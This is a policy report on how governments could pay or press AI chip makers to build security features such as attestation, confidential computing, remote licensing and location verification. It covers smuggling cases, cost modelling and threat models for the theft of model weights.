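# Government Incentives for Building Security Features into AI Chips

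## On-chip security features and the firms that would build them

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models, such as the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell. An accelerator can have on-chip security features, which are functions in the chip, its package or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's own controllers) that protect the chip or prove facts about it. Some keep thieves from copying the model a chip is running, and others could show a government which country the chip is in.

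Governments want more on-chip security features than chip firms have supplied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, limits where advanced accelerators may go, but smugglers evade the limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence of large-scale diversion and argues that a chip able to report its location reliably would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have it. Buyers mostly look for features other than security. AMD's white paper on the MI455X, its flagship accelerator, lists seven advances, all in computing, memory, networking or energy use. Most of its discussion of security is in a few paragraphs at the end of a chapter on computing, which suggests that AMD thinks its customers mainly compare chips on other features.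 A firm that adds a security feature its customers have not asked for pays for it, while much of the benefit goes to national security.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for public comments on the idea that governments should close this gap. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They recommended that the White House set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the Commerce Department reward chip firms' research with market commitments, and that NIST steer public money to research outside those firms. They also called for hostile testing of the features alongside flexible export licences, for common standards with allies, and for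 chip firms to start early. Their case rested on the claim that accelerators already had much of the necessary machinery, though it was too weak to rely on if the person holding the chip tried to defeat it.

### What the features do

Every feature below depends on a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and supports its other security checks. In Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, this is a dedicated processor, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The processor starts as soon as the GPU has power, before the host computer loads the GPU's driver, and runs code from a read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. It then checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and launches that firmware only if the signature is valid. The new firmware checks the piece after it, in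 a chain of checks called secure boot. On these GPUs, Nvidia itself must have signed the firmware, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

Secure boot keeps bad firmware from running, but it doesn't provide evidence of this to anyone outside the machine. Attestation provides that evidence through a signed statement from a chip proving which chip it is and what firmware or software it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced how this works on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU. During manufacture, the fab (the chip factory) burns a unique key into fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. Only one security engine inside the GPU can read that key. The GPU signs its report with a second key, which it derives from the identities embedded in the silicon. A remote party then checks the signature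 against Nvidia's certificates and compares the reported firmware with the expected firmware.

Confidential computing builds on attestation to hide data and models from the machine's operator while they are being processed. Encryption has long protected files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and an operator who controls the machine could then read it. With confidential computing, the central processor (CPU) first sets up a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the operator's software cannot read. The GPU boots into a matching protected state, and the two encrypt the traffic between them. Finally, the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks have succeeded, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The model is unencrypted inside the GPU's own memory, as Gu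 and colleagues note, so its safety there depends on barriers within the chip and on how hard the package is to open.

Nvidia has widened this protection with each generation. Hopper left traffic between GPUs unencrypted when eight of them worked together, but Blackwell encrypts it. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Rubin generation covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, helped by a new CPU that supports confidential computing, which Nvidia's previous CPU did not. AMD's MI455X has a root of trust in the silicon, a defence against untrusted firmware, a protected environment for data in use and optional encryption on the links between GPUs. Google has hardened its TPU accelerators since their sixth generation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes their protection as comparable to that of a typical confidential computing system, with attestation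 based on keys bound to a security chip called Titan.

Physical protection is much less advanced. Nobody can open or alter a tamper-evident chip without leaving lasting traces, which is useful if an inspector sometimes checks it. Tamper-proofing aims to defeat the attack itself, for instance with an enclosure that erases the chip's keys when its sensors detect an intrusion. CNAS called this the main technical challenge. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for Nvidia, say that confidential computing on its GPUs is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who cuts into a modern GPU package to reach the wiring is likely to destroy the silicon. That is some deterrent, but it comes from how densely the firms pack their chips, and an attacker with a crate of smuggled GPUs has enough to ruin a few while learning.

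Remote licensing makes a chip work only while it holds a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design. A small circuit in the chip generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that grants licences. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to a stored allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. Petrie chose an expiring licence over an "off" command because no command can reliably reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

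A milder form of licensing is already on the market. With Intel On Demand, customers pay to unlock functions already present in their server processors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that off-switches built into the hardware still need research and development. He is more optimistic about location verification, which means checking that a chip is in the country or at the site where it is permitted to be. In the leading method, which relies on attestation, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can make it seem nearer only by using a device closer to the server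 that can sign in the chip's name. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as achievable in the near term.

### Protecting the owner, or informing the state

Confidential computing and location verification use the same keys and attestation, but the market receives them very differently. Nvidia advertises confidential computing to companies that want to run a valuable model on hardware they do not control. It names as customers Apple, which is to use it for the servers behind its AI features, and Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it to protect models installed on clients' premises. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that have adopted it, including Microsoft Azure and IBM Cloud. Confidential computing protects the customer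 who pays for it or rents a machine that has it.

Proof of location mainly serves parties other than the chips' owner. An honest owner already knows where the chips are, and gains at most an easier time with the export authorities. Remote licensing can leave the owner worse off, because another party can then switch the chips off. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and expects many states to refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign authority can stop. O'Gara and colleagues still see some commercial appeal in the features. If regulators could rely on chips' location reports, they would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, and chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD could keep selling there. These firms might also use the features to enforce their terms of sale, for example against customers who buy cheap gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI.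 Both benefits go to the chip designer rather than the buyer, and the larger one, continued access to export markets, depends on what governments do in return.

Commercial customers and governments need protection against different attackers. A company that rents protected GPUs worries about a dishonest employee at the cloud provider or an intruder in its software, and the data centre's locks and guards deal with most of the physical risk. When a government wants to know whether a chip has been moved from Malaysia to China, the suspect is the owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. Nvidia leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, which is reasonable for GPUs rented in a data centre but a serious gap when the owner is the attacker. CNAS accordingly sorted the settings for these features into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial, with progressively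 stronger defences.

A government also has more reason than a commercial customer to examine a chip's internal design. Nvidia publishes little detail about the H100, so Gu and colleagues had to work out its design by intercepting messages between its parts and reading patents. They found that one of Nvidia's talks and its patents differ on which engine carries out attestation, though they judge that the discrepancy makes no difference to security. That may satisfy a bank renting GPUs, but an agency that plans to deny export licences based on a chip's signed report will want to know exactly what signs it.

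Still, commercial demand has already paid for much of the groundwork. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) included a talk on how attestation that Nvidia first built for confidential computing is spreading to other uses, including fleet intelligence, the monitoring of large numbers of installed chips. An incentive for location verification can therefore build on attestation that customers already wanted. Tamper evidence and remote licensing have no comparable commercial base.

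### From design to data centre

Many firms help produce a single accelerator such as the MI455X. AMD designs it, and only the designer can add logic such as the security processor, the encryption circuits and any licence checks. Adding logic is routine work, as Petrie notes that designers regularly insert ready-made blocks from other companies. His scheme would spread 10,000 licence-checking circuits across a chip and occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The designer also decides where some of the keys are stored. Petrie would hardwire the public keys that verify licences into the circuit, because writing them in later at a factory would allow mistakes and sabotage.

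AMD then sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils Instinct MI400 Series and CDNA 5 Architecture* (2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes the MI455X's computing dies on its 2-nanometre process. A foundry does not add circuits of its own to the design, but a chip can be given a secret identity during manufacture, which makes the factory a target. Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, an older guide for its Tegra chips, warns that a factory floor may not be very secure and has equipment makers encrypt the keys on their way into the fuses. For the trays that hold its network switches, Nvidia now gives each manufacturing facility a separate authority to certify device identities, which should make it easier to contain a breach at one plant.

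The next step is packaging, which uses a method called CoWoS-L to combine the MI455X's dies and 12 stacks of memory in a single package. A tamper-evident seal or enclosure would have to fit around that assembly without trapping heat or blocking connections. CNAS thought that academic and commercial hardware security laboratories could develop such enclosures, so a government could fund this part of the work without waiting for a design firm.

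Server makers then mount the packages on boards. AMD's Helios rack holds 72 MI455Xs, four to a tray. Helios is a reference design, so AMD supplies the plan and other manufacturers build and sell the racks. Security features can also be added at this stage. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a custom motherboard that carries the chip package and the Titan root of trust side by side. With a separate security chip, the designer doesn't have to change the accelerator, but an attacker with physical access to the board can reach the wiring between the two.

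DataCentreNews UK names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies adopting Helios. Data centre operators like these decide whether to switch a security feature on, but they need the right supporting components to do so. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* set minimum versions of GPU firmware and host software for confidential computing on Hopper, including for the H20 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia can therefore extend what a chip does after selling it. Secure boot on Nvidia's GPUs rejects firmware without the company's signature, so a cloud company or government that wants a new function in an installed GPU's firmware has to get it from Nvidia.

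The design firm is essential for the chip's logic and firmware, while the foundry and the packager control how keys are handled and the chip's physical shell. These companies are also subject to different governments. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia and expanding in the United States and Latin America.

### How long each route takes

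Firmware is the quickest way to add security features to AI chips. CNAS estimated that developing and deploying its mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case, and proposed starting with a firmware licence on accelerators bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. Petrie agrees that firmware is fastest but warns that it relies on single points of failure that a skilled attacker could break physically. Smugglers who already have accelerators also have no reason to install the update. CNAS proposed addressing this with a security module that stops the chip from running on outdated firmware, but the module requires hardware that must be in place before the chip is sold.

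CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, including tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. Ansari repeats this figure and cites the same team's estimate that it would take a further 4 years for enough of the world's accelerators to have the features. Both numbers come from one team, so they amount to a single informed judgement. Nvidia's record provides a partial check. The company issued early-access documentation for confidential computing on Hopper in July 2023 and reached rack-wide protection with Rubin in 2026. It therefore took about three years to extend a feature that paying customers wanted and that needed no new defences against physical attack.

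Product release cycles add to the delay because a circuit that misses the deadline for one design has to wait for the next. Nvidia launched Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. AMD announced Helios in 2025 and had it in production in 2026, according to ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026). According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses a proposal for tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips, engineers might retrofit some functions, but existing chips would operate for years with limited guarantees or none. Based on CNAS's figures, hardware work that began in January 2027 would lead to widespread coverage between mid-2032 and early 2035.

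## Why chip firms build less security than governments want

New hardware takes years to reach customers, and a design firm will start on it only if it expects to profit. Several features that governments want would lose the firm money, even when its engineers know how to build them.

### Costs to the firm, benefits to others

A smuggled AI chip mostly harms people other than the firm that designed it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The design firm earns as much on a chip that ends up in China this way as on one that stays in Malaysia. Export law does little to change this. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, and a new shell company won't be on it. *The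 Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs in about eight months. Suppliers and intermediaries face penalties if they take part in such schemes, but a firm that sold chips to an apparently honest reseller did not take part.

AI companies that buy chips will at least pay for some protection against model theft, because their models are valuable assets. They have much less reason to pay to prevent the harm a thief could do to everyone else with a stolen model, such as through cyberattacks.

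Smuggling eventually hurts the chip industry by prompting wider export controls. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to dozens more countries that it suspected of diverting chips, according to CNAS. But all exporters share that loss, so a firm that pays to stop the diversion of its own chips gets only part of the benefit, and its rivals get the rest without paying.

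Buyers also find security hard to judge. A customer can measure an accelerator's speed on the day it arrives, but a weak root of trust looks much like a strong one until an attacker breaks it. Firms with weak protection can therefore make the same claims as firms with strong protection, and buyers hesitate to pay extra for either. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price and owners of good cars stop selling. Most buyers of accelerators are large companies with their own engineers, but even specialists had to intercept messages inside the H100 to learn how its attestation worked.

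A chip's speed is easy to see, and security features can reduce it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quotes a hardware security expert who found it "very difficult" to convince hardware companies that they might have to give up some performance for security. The firm that moves first pays for the research and may end up with a slower or more expensive chip, while its rivals can wait and copy what works. Nvidia risks less than a smaller firm would, because its customers have few alternatives. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started their own chip projects, which gives some of the largest buyers an alternative to Nvidia.

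Foreign customers may also refuse to buy a chip that sends information to the US government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, thinks American chipmakers worry about this more than about the technical cost. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors. CSIS expects suppliers in countries such as France and Israel to gain if buyers look for politically neutral chips, but it doesn't estimate how many sales American firms would lose.

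Finally, tightening a chip's security can mean delaying or replacing the entire chip, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns. Major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years from concept through validation, according to CSIS. Nvidia releases chips on a two-year cycle, so a chip that is a month late loses one of the roughly 24 months in which it would have been the firm's best product.

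### What customers will pay for

Customers do pay for security when they would suffer without it. The security module in an iPhone, for example, protects the owner by helping to deter theft. CNAS gives other examples of commercial hardware security: Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

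The same self-interest creates demand for confidential computing. A bank or hospital that runs AI on its records in a rented data centre would be responsible for a leak, so it has a reason to pay for the protection. AI labs have even more to protect, and CNAS reports that leading developers have called for higher standards of physical security and confidential computing, mainly to protect their models and algorithms. Better tamper resistance would help the labs as well as the government, because a lab's own employees might use their physical access to attack its chips. CNAS doesn't say how much the labs would pay for it, though, and a lab that wants to protect its models from theft may not want to report its chips' location to the Commerce Department.

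Easier access to export markets is a less certain reward. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the features before rolling back any controls.

### The decision rule

A firm that cares only about profit builds a feature if:

**private benefit + incentive > engineering cost + added cost of all the chips + profit on lost sales + cost of delay**

The private benefit is what the firm earns from the feature without government help, for example because some buyers pay more for a chip that has it. The incentive is anything of value that a government adds, such as cash or easier access to a market. The shortfall is the amount by which the firm's costs from adding the feature exceed the private benefit, so an incentive has to be larger than the shortfall to change the firm's decision.

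The rule leaves out the benefit to the public. If two features have the same costs and earn the same from customers, the firm will treat them alike, even if one would prevent billions of dollars of harm and the other would prevent none. A government, by contrast, should pay for a feature only if the public benefit is worth more than the incentive, and it usually has to estimate both.

The reference case uses round figures for a hypothetical accelerator. A design firm plans to sell 1 million chips at $30,000 each over 24 months, for revenue of $30 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the chips, is 60 per cent, so its gross profit is $18 billion. A government wants the firm to add a security feature that would deter 1 per cent of its customers from buying the chip.

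| Item (all figures invented) | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Fixed cost | $200 million |
| Added cost of the chips | 1 million × $30 | $30 million |
| Profit on lost sales | 1% of $18 billion | $180 million |
| Total cost without delay | | $410 million |
| Private benefit | | $100 million |
| **Shortfall without delay** | $410 million − $100 million | **$310 million** |
| One month of lost sales | $18 billion ÷ 24 | $750 million |
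| **Shortfall with one month's delay** | $310 million + $750 million | **$1,060 million** |

Without a delay, the shortfall comes to $310 per chip, or about 1 per cent of the price. The extra circuitry and parts account for very little of it. Lost sales cost almost as much as engineering and are harder to predict. If the feature put off 3 per cent of customers, the shortfall would rise to $670 million. If it attracted an extra 1 per cent, the firm would make a net gain of about $50 million and need no incentive. The first case roughly fits location verification, which some customers may distrust, and the second fits confidential computing, which customers ask for.

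The lost sales also depend on what rivals do. If every design firm added the feature at the same time, customers who disliked it would have fewer alternatives, and much of the $180 million loss might disappear.

A delay of 17 days would cost the firm more than the engineering, the added cost of the chips and the lost sales combined, because the firm earns $25 million in gross profit a day. The estimate of $750 million for a month's delay assumes that the sales are never recovered, as would happen if the next generation still arrived on time and replaced the chip. If every customer waited, the firm would receive its profits a month later, which would cost it about $140 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. The cost of a real delay would probably fall between the two, because some customers would wait, some would buy the firm's older chips and others would go to a rival. A government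 can avoid much of this cost by stating its requirements before the firm begins a design.

Smaller firms face a higher cost per chip because engineering costs about the same however many chips they sell. A rival that sold 100,000 chips on the same terms and earned a tenth of the private benefit would have a shortfall of $211 million, or $2,110 per chip. An incentive for this firm would cost two-thirds as much as one for the larger firm but protect a tenth as many chips.

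### Published estimates of the costs

The most detailed published cost figures are for location verification in software. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. This is far more than the estimate Ansari cites, partly because that estimate assumes only a few dozen servers. Even at the top of CSIS's range, running the servers for five years would cost $62.5 million, less than a third of the engineering cost in the reference case. CSIS says firms would also have to pay for audits, compliance staff and incident response, but it doesn't estimate those costs.

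Nvidia's recent conduct also suggests that the software is affordable. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that will make the tool mandatory for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The announcement came a day before congressional hearings on reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Since the tool was already a year old, political pressure is a likelier reason for the new requirement than a fall in the tool's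 cost. Under the decision rule, Nvidia now had more to gain from acting.

Estimates for new hardware rest on less evidence. Petrie got his figure of 0.5 per cent of an H100's area by counting transistors. A compact circuit for checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 such circuits would use about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors. He suggests placing them in parts of the chip where signal timing is less tight, to avoid slowing it down. His calculation is for a chip that nobody has built and leaves out the cost of designing and testing the circuits.

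Another design would put a separate security processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to inspect everything passing in or out. In April 2026, Ansari found that no published work had addressed how much this would slow the chip. Data-centre accelerators have to exchange large amounts of data with one another, so the slowdown could determine whether the product sells.

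O'Gara and colleagues think it plausible that a tamper-resistant enclosure would add only a small percentage to the cost of an already expensive chip, but they give no figure. They pay more attention to the effects on operators. An enclosure can keep technicians from repairing a fault, and one that reacts to tampering can raise false alarms. If each enclosure mistakenly shut down its chip once in ten years, an operator with 10,000 chips would have almost three false alarms a day, any of which could interrupt a training run. That risk would affect a chip firm's sales more than the price of the enclosure would.

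CSIS reports that designing a leading AI GPU costs upwards of $500 million on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, and that projections for 3 nanometres and below exceed $700 million. The reference case's invented $200 million for engineering is 29 to 40 per cent of those figures. That seems high for a licence-checking circuit and far too high for location software, but it might be reasonable for a tamper-proof package that needs years of hostile testing.

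Official estimates don't show what chip security mechanisms would cost firms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) examines a bill that would require these mechanisms for exported AI chips. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. It gives no figure for firms' spending because advanced AI chips already need an export licence and the office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates. In June 2026, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) called for an analysis of the potential costs of implementing the mechanisms, which suggests that its sponsor knew of no adequate official estimate.

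Chip firms probably know more about these costs than anyone else, but they have reasons to exaggerate them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. His account is still a good reason for a government to check a firm's cost figures before basing a subsidy on them.

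### Incentives beside industry revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8 per cent and operating income of $77.5 billion. At that rate, it takes in the reference case's shortfall of $310 million in about six hours. A research grant of $100 million would equal less than two hours of its revenue.

Nvidia could afford to build the feature without help, since $310 million is 0.4 per cent of its operating income for the quarter. But its wealth doesn't make an unprofitable project more attractive. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, and a manager who proposed a feature that would lose sales would have to explain why the money shouldn't go to shareholders instead.

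A cash payment that just covered the shortfall might not persuade Nvidia either. The engineers who would build the feature could otherwise work on the next accelerator, and that work may be worth far more to the company than their salaries. The engineering cost in the decision rule should include the value of that work, which an outsider would find very hard to estimate.

Delays also cost larger companies more. If a security problem stopped all of Nvidia's sales, the company would lose about $950 million in gross profit in a day, three times the shortfall in the reference case, and about $29 billion in a month. These are upper limits, because Nvidia could still sell its older products if a new one were late. Even a small fraction of that loss would be larger than most research grants, so Nvidia is likely to care more about its launch dates and access to markets than about cash. A grant could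 make more difference to a small design firm or an independent laboratory, for which $100 million may be several years' budget.

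## From current threats to a list of needed features

A government should decide which features it wants before it offers to pay for any, and it should start from threats rather than technologies. An agency can't tell whether an accelerator needs confidential computing, for example, until it has decided which attackers the chip must resist.

### Seven questions for each threat

An agency can ask the same questions about every threat:

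1. Asset: what needs protecting, for example a chip, a model or a signing key?
2. Attacker: who wants it, and how much money and skill do they have?
3. Access: can they reach it only over a network, stand next to it for a few minutes, or keep it for months?
4. Harm: who suffers if the attack succeeds, and how badly?
5. Goal: does the defence have to prevent the attack, or is it enough to detect it?
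6. Feature: what would achieve that goal, on the chip or elsewhere?
7. Strength: how much should it cost the attacker to defeat the feature?

The harm a threat could cause limits how much the defence against it should cost. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that requirements should be proportionate to a firm's risk and its ability to comply.

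Detection is much cheaper than prevention, so the choice between them matters. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, much as international nuclear inspections do, rather than to be absolutely tamper-proof. Detection works for smuggled chips, because a government that discovers a diversion can block the same buyer's next order, but it works badly for a stolen model, because nobody can recall a copy.

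The strength of a security feature depends on whether breaking one chip helps a smuggler break the next. A smuggler has to repeat the work on each chip if every chip has its own key, but only has to succeed once if the chips share a secret or a firmware flaw affects a whole generation.

### Chips diverted to barred buyers

The largest known smuggling case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Steven Chang; and a broker, Willy Sun. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025 (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting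 Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The charges added urgency to a chip security bill, which a House committee approved a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

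Prosecutors say the defendants hid the diversion by setting out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's auditors to count. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that, according to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

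A key burned into a GPU's fuses is harder to move than a sticker. An inspector could have connected a laptop to each server, sent it a fresh random number and checked the signed reply. The replicas would have failed immediately, and the H100 and B200 GPUs in the real servers already support this kind of check, called attestation. The inspector would have to unpack each server, power it up and cut it off from outside networks so that it couldn't relay the number to a real chip in China. This takes time, but checking a random sample may be enough. If one server in 20 were a dummy, a sample of 60 would include at least one dummy about 95 per cent of the time.

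Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two methods. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both methods draw on some of the same press reports. Epoch AI also considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and that range alone could change the first total eightfold.

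Trade records and online listings also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

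Almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips went to two very large buyers, Super Micro's customer and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 smaller shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total. Large schemes may be easier to notice, and C4ADS says its own count almost certainly understates the trade. Even so, inspectors would cover much of the known problem by concentrating on the few buyers with tens of thousands of chips.

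The profits from smuggling indicate how strong location verification has to be. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler could therefore gain $15,000 to $30,000 on a chip that costs $30,000, the price in the reference case. If the only way to defeat the feature were to open each chip, and a laboratory ruined one chip for every one it unlocked, the smuggler would pay $60,000 for two chips and sell the working one for at most $60,000, leaving nothing for the laboratory. But a flaw that worked on every chip would be worth more than $1 billion to a ring that bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Separate keys for each chip and quick firmware repairs therefore matter more against commercial smugglers than an unbreakable package. A state that wanted the chips for its own programmes might pay far more than the market price, and stopping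 it would take stronger physical protection.

A chip that stops reporting its location may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or scrapped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding geolocation to firmware as a well-defined technical problem, but treats checking that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips as an open-ended problem that no technical fix will settle. Registering chips and witnessing their destruction would help more with that check than adding another circuit to the chip.

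Location verification also misses Chinese companies that use chips abroad. Fortune (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. Those chips would have passed any location check. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to use overseas cloud services, and it excludes such use from its smuggling estimate. To restrict this use, a government would need data centres to check who their customers are, which Ansari rates as achievable in the near term.

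### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In January 2024, the French AI company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Confidential computing addresses this kind of risk by letting a customer run a model without being able to read its weights.

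Other thieves are far more capable than a careless customer. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues set out five levels of attacker in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

| Level | Attacker | Illustrative resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
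| 4 | Leading state cyber agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND matched each attacker with a security level. A company at security level 3, for example, can probably stop a crime syndicate but not a leading state agency.

RAND described 38 distinct ways to steal model weights and recommended confidential computing as one defence among many. Confidential computing does little to stop theft by the developer's staff who are authorised to handle the unencrypted weights. Attestation can prove that a server loaded the approved software, but a bug in that software could still leak the model.

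Ansari points to further weaknesses in protected environments. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a processor's power use or timing, and researchers repeatedly found such leaks in Intel's SGX, a protected environment for CPUs. Encryption methods built into the hardware can also become obsolete, and replacing them means replacing the chip. Confidential computing should therefore be only one layer of protection for a valuable model.

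A data centre can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights took up 1 terabyte, copying them out through a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, which would give the defenders time to notice. Such a limit can slow even a thief who has defeated the protection on the chip. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data among its security measures in May 2025.

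Defence against states takes more than technology. Of the compliance schemes they outline, Mitch and colleagues expect legally enforced standards to protect best against state attackers. That scheme includes in-person inspections and penetration tests, in which government hackers try to break in. Voluntary schemes would probably have to demand less to get firms to join. An agency could reasonably pay for confidential computing that protects against level 3, but for levels 4 and 5 it should put facility security first.

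### Tampering during design or manufacture

A spy at a design firm or a fab might weaken the root of trust in every chip of a generation before any customer received one. This would probably take a level 4 or 5 attacker, and there is little public evidence that it has happened to AI chips. In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on Super Micro's server boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has published physical proof.

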